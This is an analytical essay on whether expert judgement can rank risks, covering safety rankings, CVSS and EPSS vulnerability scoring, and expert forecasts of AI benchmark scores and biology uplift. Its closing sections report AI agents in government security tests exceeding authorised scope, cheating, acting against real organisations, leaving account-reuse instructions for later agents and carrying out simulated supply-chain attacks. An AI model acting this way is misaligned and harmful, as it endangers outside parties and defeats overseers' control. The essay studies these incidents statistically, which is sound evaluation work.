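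Strigini adds that it is more reasonable to believe an expert who predicts that a system will miss a very strict target than one who predicts success. Experts may well have seen similar projects fail, but they can't have seen many succeed. By the same reasoning, the top of an expert ranking should be more reliable than the bottom. This fits the simulator studies, in which most teams could identify the hardest tasks but couldn't tell the easier ones apart.

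None of the tests above isolates the effect of feedback. Readers see common words every day, but nobody tells them how accurate their frequency estimates are, so the result for words is evidence that practice on a fair sample helps, rather than feedback. The underwriters had good data and gained only a little. Academics rarely record their forecasts of experiments, so they may have had little chance to learn from their mistakes. That would explain why experience didn't help them, but so would the difficulty of learning the task.

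A stronger test would give regular results to some experts but not others, then compare the two groups' rankings a year later. Until someone does this, the size of the true difference is the best supported of the three explanations. A larger difference makes rankings more accurate only on average. Lightning killed 52 times as many people as botulism, but most judges in both groups chose botulism as the more common cause of death.

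If experience is a poor guide, analysts can select people by testing them, much as Cooke does with calibration questions. In DellaVigna and Pope's experiment, people who accurately predicted one simple version of the task tended to do well on the others. The researchers used this and other measures, such as the time people took, to pick the best fifth of the undergraduates and PhD students. This group outperformed the academics by 15% on forecasts not used in the selection. But the measures worked less well for the academics than for the amateurs. They also predicted the size of people's errors better than the quality of their rankings, so an analyst who needs a good ranking should test people on ranking.

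### Judgement beyond the evidence

Rae and Alexander argue that safety analysts routinely use expert judgement for purposes that nobody has validated. They object to claims such as a definite ranking of the risks to cargo ships, derived from processed expert opinions, and say they would like researchers to stop making them.

Rae and Alexander argue that experimenters usually choose questions with known answers, which gives an advantage to people who have seen the data. But analysts who assess major accidents need answers where such data don't exist. These experts have too few past cases to draw on, and the ones they remember may differ from the case they are assessing. They also get no feedback, so a long career doesn't necessarily make them better, though it may make them more confident. Rae and Alexander cite evidence that experts give narrower ranges than lay people without being more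 accurate.

They make an exception for causes that experts understand well. An engineer who calculates how a fire will spread, or whether a loaded beam will hold, applies known laws to a known starting point. This advantage is greatest when a few physical laws from one field determine the outcome, and it shrinks when it is unclear what the model should include. For example, estimating how a given amount of carbon dioxide will affect global temperature is very different from predicting how governments will respond.

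Rae and Alexander argue that complicated ways of combining expert opinions don't solve the problem. They cite a review that found more than 30 papers on one such technique, Bayesian belief networks, for maritime accidents alone. Most of the papers claimed greater objectivity or less bias, but none showed that the technique made estimates more accurate. They make the same complaint about the analytic hierarchy process, which turns paired comparisons into numerical weights. One paper on it reported that managers felt more confident, which would be a drawback if the ranking was wrong. They accept that a simple average of several experts' estimates is nearly always better than one expert's estimate.

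Rae and Alexander go further than the evidence when they say that experts lose their advantage if nobody knows the answer until after the estimate. The submarine engineers ranked repairs before the missions and did well, though with only five recurrences. The academics in DellaVigna and Pope's study hadn't seen the results either, and their average forecast had a rank correlation of 0.83 with them. Neither case involved rare disasters, which are Rae and Alexander's main concern, but both show that experts can sometimes predict an order they couldn't have looked up. Most safety rankings haven't been validated, so we don't know how good they are, and some may be quite good.

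The main defence of expert judgement is that there may be nothing else to use. Strigini calls engineering judgement the crucial resource in many decisions with strict safety requirements, because more solid evidence is missing. Someone has to decide whether a plant may operate, and refusing to consult engineers wouldn't make the decision better informed.

Strigini advises against relying on an expert's intuitive estimates of probability unless there are good grounds for trusting that expert on that particular problem. He suggests asking if the expert has usually been right and can explain their reasoning well enough for someone else to check it. Rae and Alexander similarly want experts to describe causes and uncertainties instead of supplying numbers. The remaining disagreement is mostly about whether an untested ranking is better than none.

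That partly depends on the alternatives, which usually include more than having no ranking. Newspaper counts matched the students on causes of death, and undergraduates matched professors at ordering experiments. An analyst can easily compare an expert panel's order with one from a simple rule or a group of non-experts. If the orders are the same, the experts have added nothing to the ranking, although their reasons may still be useful. If the orders differ, the analyst knows which pairs to investigate first.

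It also depends on how people use the ranking. If a plant's managers use it to decide which pumps to inspect first, the inspections will probably reveal a mistake fairly soon. If they stop inspecting the pumps at the bottom of the list, they may not discover the mistake until one of those pumps fails.

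## Severity scores and the software vulnerabilities attackers exploit

People who misuse a system intend the harm and choose the target and method, whereas pumps, wires and reactor crews fail unintentionally. How often attackers hit a system therefore depends on what they want, how much money and effort the attack would take, and what else they could do instead.

Suppose two flaws in a company's software give an attacker the same access. One takes a day to exploit (use in an attack) and the other takes two. If attackers always choose the quicker route, every attack will use the first flaw, although it is only twice as easy. Once the company repairs it, attackers will move to the second flaw, which they had not used before. An expert could judge the difficulty of both flaws correctly and still badly misjudge the share of attacks that use each one.

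Attackers also differ in their aims. In *When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge*, Hellsten, Herttuainen and colleagues (2026) compared scoring systems on a reconstruction of the Ukrainian power network that attackers hit in 2015. They point out that equipment in power substations gets very low predicted probabilities of attack because criminals would struggle to make money from it. Those low probabilities offer little reassurance to a grid operator facing attackers who aren't after money.

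Publishing a ranking can change which vulnerabilities attackers are most likely to exploit. If defenders neglect the flaws at the bottom of the list, attackers may start using them. Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues (2023) raised this possibility for their own ranking in *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization*, but knew of no evidence that it had happened.

Computer security has recorded far more attacks than most fields have recorded serious failures. A public catalogue that assigns identifiers to known software flaws, or vulnerabilities, listed more than 318,000 by mid-2026. Sensors detect attacks on around 12,000 of them every month. Research that Jacobs and colleagues cite found that companies fix about 15.5% of their open vulnerabilities in a month, so they need to rank which to fix first. Two well-known rankings use very different methods.

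### From categories to a score

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates vulnerabilities from 0 to 10. FIRST, a non-profit association of security incident teams, maintains it, and security specialists have since adapted it for AI as the AI Vulnerability Scoring System. An analyst picks a category for each of several properties of a vulnerability, and a formula turns the categories into a number. In version 3.1, which is still in wide use, the easiest and most damaging kind of attack gets these weights:

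| Property | Category | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Where the attacker can be | Anywhere on the network | 0.85 |
| Complexity of the attack | Low | 0.77 |
| Account privileges needed | None | 0.85 |
| Help needed from a user | None | 0.85 |
| Loss of confidentiality | High | 0.56 |
| Loss of integrity | High | 0.56 |
| Loss of availability | High | 0.56 |

If the damage stays within the vulnerable component, the score is the sum of two parts:

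Exploitability = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.89

Impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − 0.56)³] = 5.87

The sum is 9.76, which the formula rounds up to 9.8. If the attacker needs a user to click on something, the fourth weight drops to 0.62 and the score falls to 8.8. Scores from 7.0 to 8.9 are "high", and scores of 9.0 or higher are "critical".

Critics have called the CVSS formula unintuitive and unjustified. The US standards institute NIST tested it against the opinions of the experts who maintain CVSS. In NIST's *Measuring the CVSS Base Score Equation*, the formula's scores differ by 0.13 points on average, and by 0.40 at most, from the closest scores that fully match those opinions. The formula therefore reflects its maintainers' opinions fairly well, but NIST's test didn't use any data on attacks.

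The analysts who pick the categories don't always agree either. Hellsten and colleagues describe a survey of 196 CVSS users in which different people rated the same vulnerability differently, and some people's ratings changed over time.

### Experts' comparisons in version 4.0

For version 4.0, FIRST replaced the formula with a ranking based on paired comparisons. The new version has about 15 million combinations of categories, far too many for experts to compare. The developers began by sorting these combinations into 270 groups, according to FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 User Guide* (2023).

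They did this by merging categories that matter in similar ways. CERT/CC's *CVSS v4 Equivalence Set EQ1* gives one of the rules, which has three levels. A vulnerability is at the highest level if an attacker can exploit it over a network, without an account and without help from a user. It is at the middle level if only one or two of these conditions hold and the attacker doesn't need physical access. All other vulnerabilities are at the lowest level.

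Experts then compared the groups in pairs and judged which was more severe. The 270 groups make 36,315 pairs, which would take one person about 180 hours to judge at the pace of the nuclear instructors in the 1984 trial. FIRST relied on volunteers, who presumably shared the work.

The developers used the Elo algorithm, which ranks chess players by their results, to turn the experts' answers into an order. Like the Bradley–Terry model, it converts a difference in scores into the odds that one item beats the other. On the usual chess scale, a lead of 100 points means that an expert would pick the higher-scoring group about 64% of the time. FIRST considers the order reliable because different settings of the algorithm gave similar results. This shows that the calculation is stable but doesn't show whether the experts were right.

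The numbers attached to that order are based on much less evidence. FIRST asked a committee of more than 30 members where "medium", "high" and "critical" should begin, and averaged the answers of the five who replied. The developers then fitted the groups into the scores available within each band, such as the eleven scores from 9.0 to 10.0, and made small adjustments for individual categories. A score of 8 therefore doesn't mean twice as much harm as a score of 4.

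### Learning from recorded attacks

The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), which a FIRST working group oversees, estimates the probability that someone will try to exploit a vulnerability in the next 30 days. Its developers train a statistical model on past attacks instead of asking experts which vulnerabilities look worse, and they publish new estimates every day.

To train version 3 of EPSS, Jacobs and colleagues collected 6.4 million observations, each recording that sensors had detected an attack on a particular vulnerability on a particular day. They also gathered 1,477 facts about each vulnerability, such as its age, the maker of the affected software, how often people mentioned it on Twitter and whether anyone had published code for attacking it. The model consists of many small decision trees, each correcting some of the errors of the earlier ones. Published attack code had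 the most influence on the predictions. Fifteen of the inputs came from CVSS categories, so EPSS still uses some expert judgement.

The researchers trained the model on data up to the end of October 2022, made predictions on 1 December and compared them with the attacks of the next 30 days. The predicted probabilities closely matched the observed frequencies. The Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the prediction and the outcome (1 for an attack, 0 for none), was 0.016. A low score is easier to achieve when attacks are rare. Sensors recorded attacks on only about 4% of vulnerabilities that month, so a forecaster who gave every vulnerability a probability of 4% would have scored about 0.04. The model did clearly better. Unlike CVSS, it estimates the probability of attack as well as ranking the vulnerabilities.

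Empirical Security, the company that now builds EPSS, has to keep retraining the model. Its *Introducing EPSS v4* reports that version 3 became slightly less accurate over two years. Version 5 followed on 15 June 2026. The company's *EPSS V5 Is Here* gives the new version a score of 0.633 for ranking exploited vulnerabilities above the rest, compared with 0.514 for version 4 on the same data. Random guesses would score about 0.025 and a perfect ranking 1. Empirical Security sells support for EPSS, so independent tests would be more convincing.

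Empirical Security also notes that Anthropic has recommended EPSS to security teams preparing for a surge of vulnerabilities as AI speeds up their discovery. If AI also makes attacks easier, attackers may turn to vulnerabilities that weren't worth the effort before, and a model trained on older attacks would score them too low until it was trained on newer data.

### Coverage and efficiency

Security researchers usually judge a ranking by the coverage and efficiency a company would achieve if it repaired every vulnerability ranked above some cut-off. Coverage is the share of exploited vulnerabilities that the company would repair. Efficiency is the share of repaired vulnerabilities that attackers exploited. A company that repaired everything would have full coverage but very low efficiency.

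Empirical Security compared version 4 of EPSS with the common policy of fixing every vulnerability with a CVSS score of 7 or higher. The table scales the percentages from that comparison to 10,000 vulnerabilities, of which attackers exploit 400 in the following month.

| Policy | Repaired | Exploited among those repaired | Coverage | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVSS of 7 or higher | 5,070 | 298 | 298/400 = 75% | 298/5,070 = 6% |
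| EPSS, cut-off with equal coverage | 630 | 298 | 298/400 = 75% | 298/630 = 47% |
| Random choice | 5,070 | 203 | 203/400 = 51% | 203/5,070 = 4% |

The EPSS policy protects against as many exploited vulnerabilities as the CVSS policy, with about an eighth of the work. CVSS scores provide some information about what attackers will use, but choosing by them is only slightly better than choosing the same number of vulnerabilities at random.

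Jacobs and colleagues found a similar difference when they held the amount of work constant. Repairing about 15% of all vulnerabilities gave a coverage of 33.5% with CVSS and 90.4% with version 3 of EPSS. They also tried repairing only the vulnerabilities with a ready-made attack in Metasploit, a popular toolkit for security testing. This simple rule had an efficiency of 60.5% but a coverage of only 14.9%. A company with very little time could therefore do quite well without a scoring system.

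### Tests on new vulnerabilities

The developers' tests include vulnerabilities of all ages, and attack code for many of the old ones has long been in circulation. New vulnerabilities are probably harder to rank. *Ties at the Top* (Martinuz and Ceravolo, 2026) reconstructed each vulnerability's scores as of 30 days after its publication and selected the top 5% by each system. It checked which of these entered the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue, a list kept by the US cybersecurity agency CISA, within the next 180 days. Both groups in the table had scores from version 4 of EPSS.

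| | Published March–December 2025 | Published January–March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities | 38,368 | 15,141 |
| Selected by each system | 1,919 | 758 |
| Later entered the catalogue | 40 | 11 |
| Of these, in the CVSS selection | 5 | 4 |
| Of these, in the EPSS selection | 16 | 3 |
| Expected from a random selection | 2 | 0.6 |

For 2025, EPSS had 40% coverage and CVSS had 12.5%. Efficiency was low for both, at 0.83% for EPSS and 0.26% for CVSS, because so few of the vulnerabilities reached the catalogue. The 2026 results slightly favour CVSS, but a difference of one case out of only 11 means very little.

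Ties largely determined the CVSS result. In the 2025 group, 3,743 vulnerabilities scored exactly 9.8, but only 1,678 places were available for them. Martinuz and Ceravolo filled those places with the earliest published. Other choices among the tied vulnerabilities would have included between 3 and 9 of the 40, still well below the 16 for EPSS. For 2026 the range was 1 to 5, so the choice could have put either system ahead.

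Only two of the 40 cases in 2025 were in both selections. This may suggest that a company should use both systems, though the results were mixed. Repairing every vulnerability on at least one of the 2025 lists would have taken 3,570 repairs and covered 19 cases, while EPSS alone covered 20 when the researchers extended its list to 3,837. In the 2026 group, the combined lists covered five cases and a longer EPSS list covered three.

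A vulnerability's CVSS ranking can depend heavily on who supplied the score, as happened with CVE-2025-68613. A week after publication, it had a CVSS score of 9.9 and an EPSS probability of 3.5%, and both systems selected it. By day 30, the US National Vulnerability Database had issued its own CVSS score of 8.8. The researchers gave the database's scores priority, so the vulnerability dropped out of the CVSS selection. By then its EPSS probability had risen to 64%, and it entered the catalogue in March 2026.

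More than half of the later cases in each group were in neither system's selection. Another 92 vulnerabilities from the 2025 group entered the catalogue before the 30 days were up, more than twice as many as entered afterwards, so a company that waited a month for better information would have been too late for those.

Koscinski, Nelson and colleagues (2025), in *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals*, judged EPSS much less favourably. They found that of all 1,226 vulnerabilities then in the KEV catalogue, only 19.9% had reached an EPSS probability of 0.5 before they were listed. Of 600 Microsoft vulnerabilities from 2024, 13 were in the catalogue. Twelve of these had CVSS scores above 7, but only one had an EPSS probability above 0.1.

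These figures are a poor test of a ranking. If 1,000 vulnerabilities each have a 5% chance of exploitation, attackers will exploit about 50 of them. A perfectly calibrated model will have given all 50 a probability far below 0.5, but it can still have ranked them above nearly all other vulnerabilities. The CVSS result also looks less impressive once we count the false alarms, because more than half of the 600 vulnerabilities were in its top three bands. Even if only 300 had to be repaired to catch the 12 exploited ones, the efficiency would be 4%. Some of the EPSS scores came from its first two versions, which were much less accurate.

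The study also found that more than 22% of the catalogue's entries had no EPSS score before they were listed. This criticism is harder to answer, because EPSS covers only published vulnerabilities and so gives no warning of flaws that attackers discover first.

### Whether the comparison is fair

FIRST states that the basic CVSS score measures severity and that nobody should use it alone to assess risk. Users who want the score to reflect current threats and their own networks have to add that information themselves, because public databases typically carry only the basic score.

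CVSS's low efficiency doesn't show that the experts who built it put vulnerabilities in the wrong order of severity. Similarly, a magnitude 8 earthquake is worse than a magnitude 6, even though magnitude 6 earthquakes are more common. To test the experts' order, researchers would need to know how much damage each exploited vulnerability caused, and Koscinski and colleagues note that comprehensive data of this kind don't exist.

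The defence doesn't help a company that repairs everything with a score of 7 or higher. Such a company uses severity to decide what to repair first, and the comparison shows that it wastes most of its effort if its aim is to stop the attacks that occur.

Replacing CVSS with EPSS would create the opposite problem, because EPSS ignores damage. Suppose vulnerability A has a 20% chance of being exploited and would cost the company $10,000, while B has a 2% chance and would cost $1 million. EPSS ranks A first, but the expected loss is $2,000 for A and $20,000 for B. Coverage also ignores damage, since it counts A and B equally. Multiplying the EPSS probability by the CVSS score wouldn't give the expected loss, because CVSS scores aren't proportional to damage.

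CVSS also partly accounts for the attacker. Exploitability contributes 3.9 of the 9.8 points in the worked example, and its categories describe properties that attackers do seem to prefer. In the data of Jacobs and colleagues, vulnerabilities that need no account privileges made up 88% of those exploited in a month, but they also made up 70% of all vulnerabilities. Experts can identify the properties that make an attack easy, but attackers use only a few of the tens of thousands of easy options they have.

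The two systems also use different information. The CVSS base score doesn't change when someone publishes attack code, while EPSS takes it into account the next day. The comparison therefore can't show whether a statistical model beats experts who have the same facts. A fairer test would give a panel of experts the same daily information as the model and ask which vulnerabilities attackers would exploit next.

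### Gaps in the record of attacks

Most of the sensors that supplied data for version 3 of EPSS detected attacks by their signatures, so they missed any attack for which nobody had written a signature. They mostly monitored the points where company networks meet the internet, and were less suited to detecting attacks on medical devices, cars or industrial equipment. They also recorded failed attempts and harmless probes by researchers, although Jacobs and colleagues think the probes were a small share of the recorded activity.

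These gaps make EPSS look more accurate than it is, because its developers train and test the model on data from the same sensors. If the sensors never detect attacks on a certain kind of industrial controller, the model will learn to give that controller's vulnerabilities a low probability of exploitation, and those predictions will look correct in the test even if attackers are exploiting the vulnerabilities.

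The KEV catalogue has different gaps. It records when CISA listed a vulnerability, which may be long after the first attack, and attackers may have exploited vulnerabilities that it doesn't list. According to Hellsten and colleagues, the catalogue focuses on systems used by the US federal government, and its entry conditions can exclude dangerous vulnerabilities that have no patch.

The catalogue and the sensor data overlap little. In December 2022, the catalogue contained only 5.9% of the vulnerabilities that the sensors recorded attempts to exploit, and the sensors recorded no attempts that month on almost half of the catalogue's entries. Coverage of 40% measured against the catalogue therefore can't be compared with coverage of 75% measured against the sensor data.

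A record can change even when the same developers keep it. Version 4 of EPSS added data on malware, which Empirical Security's *EPSS* gives as the probable reason the same cut-off no longer flags the same share of vulnerabilities. A company that kept its old cut-off could have had a longer or shorter repair list the day after the update, even if attackers had done nothing new.

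## Expert forecasts and measured results for AI systems

None of the forecasting studies described below asked experts to rank several AI models by how likely each was to fail, so they give no rank correlation between predicted and observed orders of models. Other studies may have asked for such rankings. Forecasters have mostly predicted levels, such as the best score any model would reach by a certain date. In two cases their numbers also imply an order that we can check, once for a set of tests and once for people working with and without AI.

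### Forecasts of test scores

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI scientists, economists, other experts and superforecasters (people with a track record of accurate forecasts). In late 2025, it asked the panel to predict the highest score AI would reach on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a test of difficult programming problems. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert predicted 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% after the survey closed.

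The institute took this as a sign that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress. That is probably right, but the score is weak evidence for it. A reader commented under the post that the test had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. A model with a 14% chance of solving each problem would solve at least five about 5% of the time, and testing many models makes it more likely that one of them sets a record by luck. The same reader noted that when the institute asked its question, four models were tied for the lead with one solved problem each. Nobody could have used those scores to check a ranking of the four models.

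For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters predicted when AI would match a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. Most expected this to happen after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had already done it by April 2025. The institute had earlier found that experts and superforecasters also underestimated progress on the MATH, MMLU and QuaLITY benchmarks.

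Experts can make errors this large and still rank the systems correctly, just as they can when they all estimate failure rates at a tenth of their true values. They reverse the order of two systems only if they overrate the weaker one, relative to the stronger one, by more than the true gap between them. An expert who is too pessimistic about all AI models by a similar amount will rarely do this unless the models are nearly equal.

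A ranking based on forecasts is less reliable when the forecast errors differ from item to item. Around the start of 2025, the AI Digest website surveyed 421 people, asking them to predict the best scores that AI would reach on several benchmarks by the end of that year. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, later compared the median forecasts with the results. Most respondents came through the website's newsletter and its posts on X, and those with professional or academic experience in AI mostly had five years or less, so they weren't an expert panel.

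| Benchmark | Best score at the start | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Verified (software repairs) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (computer security competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

(The table leaves out a fifth benchmark, RE-Bench, which uses a different scale. The forecast for it was 1.1 and the result was 1.13.)

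The forecasts ranked five of the six pairs of benchmarks correctly, for a Kendall's tau of 0.67. They put SWE-Bench Verified and Cybench in the wrong order. Forecasters expected the SWE-Bench Verified score to be 26 points higher than the Cybench score, but it was about one point lower. They overestimated SWE-Bench Verified by 7 points and underestimated Cybench by 20.

Epoch AI suggests two reasons for the Cybench error. Some respondents expected the test to be hard and didn't extrapolate from past scores. Others thought developers would avoid reporting high scores on a hacking test because these would attract scrutiny. The second reason applies much more to security than to mathematics or office work, so it lowered the Cybench forecast without affecting most of the others.

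A tau of 0.67 also overstates what the forecasters knew. The benchmarks were already in the forecast order at the start of the year, so assuming that the order would not change would have worked equally well. Predicting which scores would rise most is harder. In the order of the table, the forecasts imply gains of 16, 27, 36 and 16 points, and the actual gains were 9, 47, 48 and 17. Only software and mathematics, with forecast gains of 16.3 and 16.0, are in the wrong order, which again gives a tau of 0.67.

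However, several weeks after releasing the survey, its organisers updated the starting scores to include OpenAI's new o3 model. Before the update, the best scores were 55% on SWE-Bench Verified and 2% on FrontierMath. If we measure the gains from these older scores, tau falls to 0. Anyone testing whether experts can predict changes in risk should therefore record what the experts believed the starting point was.

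The survey also asked about risk more directly. OpenAI rates its models from low to critical in several areas of risk, and respondents estimated the probability that each rating would rise during the year. The medians were 65% for model autonomy, 60% for cybersecurity and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. All three ratings rose, so the outcomes can't show whether the forecasters ranked the areas correctly. OpenAI dropped a fourth area, persuasion, from its framework. The Brier score for the three forecasts is about 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 for answering 50% every time. Because OpenAI assigns the ratings itself, the forecasts partly test how well outsiders can predict a company's assessment of its own models.

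### Forecasts of uplift in the laboratory

Forecasters made the opposite error when they predicted how much AI would help people with physical work. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading AI models of mid-2025, with the models' safety filters turned off. Over eight weeks, they worked alone on tasks that resemble the steps needed to produce a virus. The main measure was whether participants completed three core tasks.

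Before the results were known, 77 people predicted the success rate in each group. Parry, Williams and colleagues report the median forecasts in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The table also shows the rates that Hong and colleagues assumed when they planned the trial.

| | Internet only | Internet and AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
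| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% | 2.25 |
| Planners' assumption | 18.8% | 40.4% | 2.1 |
| Result | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 0.8 |

(The remaining 30 forecasters were biosecurity experts, whose medians fell between those of the virologists and the superforecasters.)

The forecast for the AI group was far too high. If the true success rate had been 27%, the chance of four or fewer successes among 77 people would have been less than one in a million. The forecast for the other group was better than it seems, since a true rate of 12% would produce five or fewer successes among 76 people about 9% of the time.

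The trial shows that the forecasters expected far too many people to succeed with AI, but it can't show that they were wrong about which group would succeed more often, or about the ratio of the two success rates. The group without AI had the higher rate, but the difference was one person. The 95% interval for the ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62, which includes both 2.25, the forecasters' ratio, and 1, which would mean no uplift.

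The trial was too small to reliably detect an effect of AI because so few people succeeded. Hong and colleagues calculate that, at the success rate observed without AI, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. The median forecasts imply a 2.7-fold increase. If AI had really raised the success rate from 6% to 8%, a trial of this size would still show fewer successes in the AI group about a quarter of the time.

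The rest of the data suggest that AI helped a little. The AI group had the higher success rate on four of the five individual tasks, although none of the differences was statistically significant among all the participants. The largest difference was in cell culture, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without. Hong and colleagues also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had the higher completion rate on 21 of them. Using a statistical model that pools data from all the tasks, they estimated the ratio for the three core tasks at 1.32, with a 95% interval from 0.69 to 2.35. They designed this analysis after seeing how few people had succeeded, so it carries less weight than the main result.

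The virologists' forecasts were the furthest from the actual success rates, but the ratio of their median forecasts, 1.3, almost exactly matches the pooled estimate. This may well be a coincidence, since the interval is wide and the ratio of two medians doesn't represent any one virologist's opinion. Still, it shows that a panel can be very wrong about success rates and close on the relative difference between them. A regulator who chose the superforecasters because they predicted success rates more accurately would not necessarily have got a better estimate of uplift.

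It is also unclear whether superforecasters are better at forecasting levels in general. None of the differences between groups in this survey was statistically significant at the 5% level. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers 38 questions from a 2022 tournament with 169 participants and finds that experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall.

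The planners' expectations about individual tasks were wrong in both directions. More than half of the beginners managed cell culture with only the internet, even though it depends on manual skills that people usually learn from a mentor. Molecular cloning and virus production were much harder than pilot tests and expert advice had suggested. An analyst who used the planners' expectations to rank the tasks by how likely a beginner was to fail could easily have put them in the wrong order.

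Between the second and eighth weeks of the trial, participants without AI became more convinced that it would have helped them, while those with AI became less convinced that it did. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource. An expert who has only read about a system's test scores is in much the same position as the group without AI.

The advantage of AI is much clearer in tasks done on a computer than in laboratory work. Scale AI, which supplies data and evaluations to AI developers, gave non-experts ten tasks from biology benchmarks, and those with AI consistently did better than those with only internet search. The forecasts for the laboratory would have been more accurate for a test like this, at least about which group would do better.

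Experts underestimated how soon AI would match virologists on a written test and overestimated how much it would help beginners in a laboratory. Raising every expert estimate to correct the first error would have made the second one worse. The two errors could also distort a ranking that covers several kinds of misuse. Experts might rank threats that need only computer work too low and threats that need practical skill too high, even if they rank AI models correctly within each kind of misuse.

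In an account published by METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, one of the trial's authors values the recorded predictions because they show how far the result should change people's minds. The result changed the forecasters' views modestly. Of the 65 who answered a second survey, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. They also predicted that 7% of the AI group would succeed if researchers repeated the trial with 2026 models, and 11% with 2030 models.

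To check small differences like these, such as a success rate of 7% against one of 5%, researchers would need about 2,200 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The original trial had 153 participants and cost $1.9 million, and developers released four new leading models while it was running. But according to METR, most of the costs are fixed, and letting participants use an additional model is straightforward. Researchers could therefore compare several models in one trial and ask experts to rank them beforehand, provided they measured intermediate steps, which many more people complete.

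### Unsanctioned actions in a security test

Tests of AI agents, which carry out tasks by themselves, are cheaper to repeat than trials with people. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures what leading models can do in simulated computer networks. In July 2026, some of the agents in one such test acted against real people and organisations on the internet without authorisation. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs and finds no evidence of harm. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

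The counts alone don't show which model was more likely to do this, because the models had different numbers of runs. Both of Sol's actions occurred in a single run, so the other nine runs were of Mythos 5.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models together | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Mythos 5 failed in 21% of its runs and Sol in 3%, a ratio of about seven. If the runs were independent and the two models equally likely to fail, a difference this large would occur about 2% of the time.

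But the runs weren't independent. Most of the actions came from one sustained effort by a Mythos 5 agent, which left public offers to collaborate and instructions for reusing its accounts. Later agents found and used these. In the extreme case, all nine Mythos 5 runs would count as one event and its consequences. The comparison would then be one event in 43 runs against one in 35, which would not show which system is riskier. The number of independent events is probably between one and nine, so the ratio of seven is best treated as a reason to investigate further.

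The conditions may have differed between the models too. In some runs, an error in the instructions led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the task without exceeding its scope. If this error affected a larger share of Mythos 5's runs than of Sol's, it would have inflated Mythos 5's rate relative to Sol's. However, AISI notes that some agents misbehaved even with correct instructions. OpenAI adds that nobody had explicitly told the agents how they could and couldn't use the internet.

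The other five models had no failures, but they averaged only about nine runs each, so this is weak evidence that their failure rates are lower than Mythos 5's. A model with Mythos 5's failure rate would complete nine independent runs without a failure about 12% of the time.

An earlier AISI result would have suggested a different order. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that in AISI's security tests, OpenAI's Sol tried to cheat in 12.6% of runs and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%. AISI published these figures on 21 July, four days before the first of the unsanctioned actions. Anyone relying on them would have expected the OpenAI model to cause more trouble than the Anthropic one in the next test.

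This isn't a fair test of the earlier figures, since Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 are different models. AISI also defined cheating broadly, as any prohibited or out-of-scope action taken to complete the task, and most such cheating needn't involve real people. A model that often commits minor violations may still be less likely than another to commit a serious one.

### Two tests that put the same models in opposite orders

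A clearer reversal involves GPT-5.6 Sol and its successor, GPT-6 Astra. When OpenAI released Astra on 3 September 2026, it described the model as its most aligned so far, meaning the one whose behaviour best matched what users intend. It cited a new test of whether models exceed their authorised scope when a task is difficult or impossible. Without the safeguards used in the public product, Sol went beyond the authorised target in 48% of cases and Astra in none. In its safety overview, OpenAI also rated Astra as significantly less likely than Sol to take misaligned and potentially destructive actions in realistic browsing and office settings.

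On 28 September, AISI announced that Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than OpenAI's earlier models. (In a supply-chain attack, the attacker tampers with software that the real target relies on.)

Either test ranks systems more reliably when it includes more runs. By the rule of three, a system with no failures in 50 cases could still have a failure rate of about 6%. OpenAI acknowledges in Astra's system card, which describes the model's safety tests, that observing no failures doesn't establish reliability in other settings.

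Both results could be correct, even with thousands of runs, because OpenAI tested whether a model stays within its scope when it gets stuck, while AISI looked for one particular kind of attack. OpenAI built its test after its agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July. Astra may have become more careful in situations like those in that test without becoming more careful in others. When a developer trains a model to avoid known failures, the model's results will probably improve most on tests that resemble those failures.

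Astra's greater ability could also explain part of the difference. Suppose two models attempt an attack equally often, but the stronger one gets four times as far. If testers count only attacks that reach a certain stage, the stronger model will seem more willing to attack, even though it is only more capable. This distinction may not matter much for predicting harm, but it matters to a developer choosing between more training and tighter restrictions. A single percentage can't separate willingness from ability.

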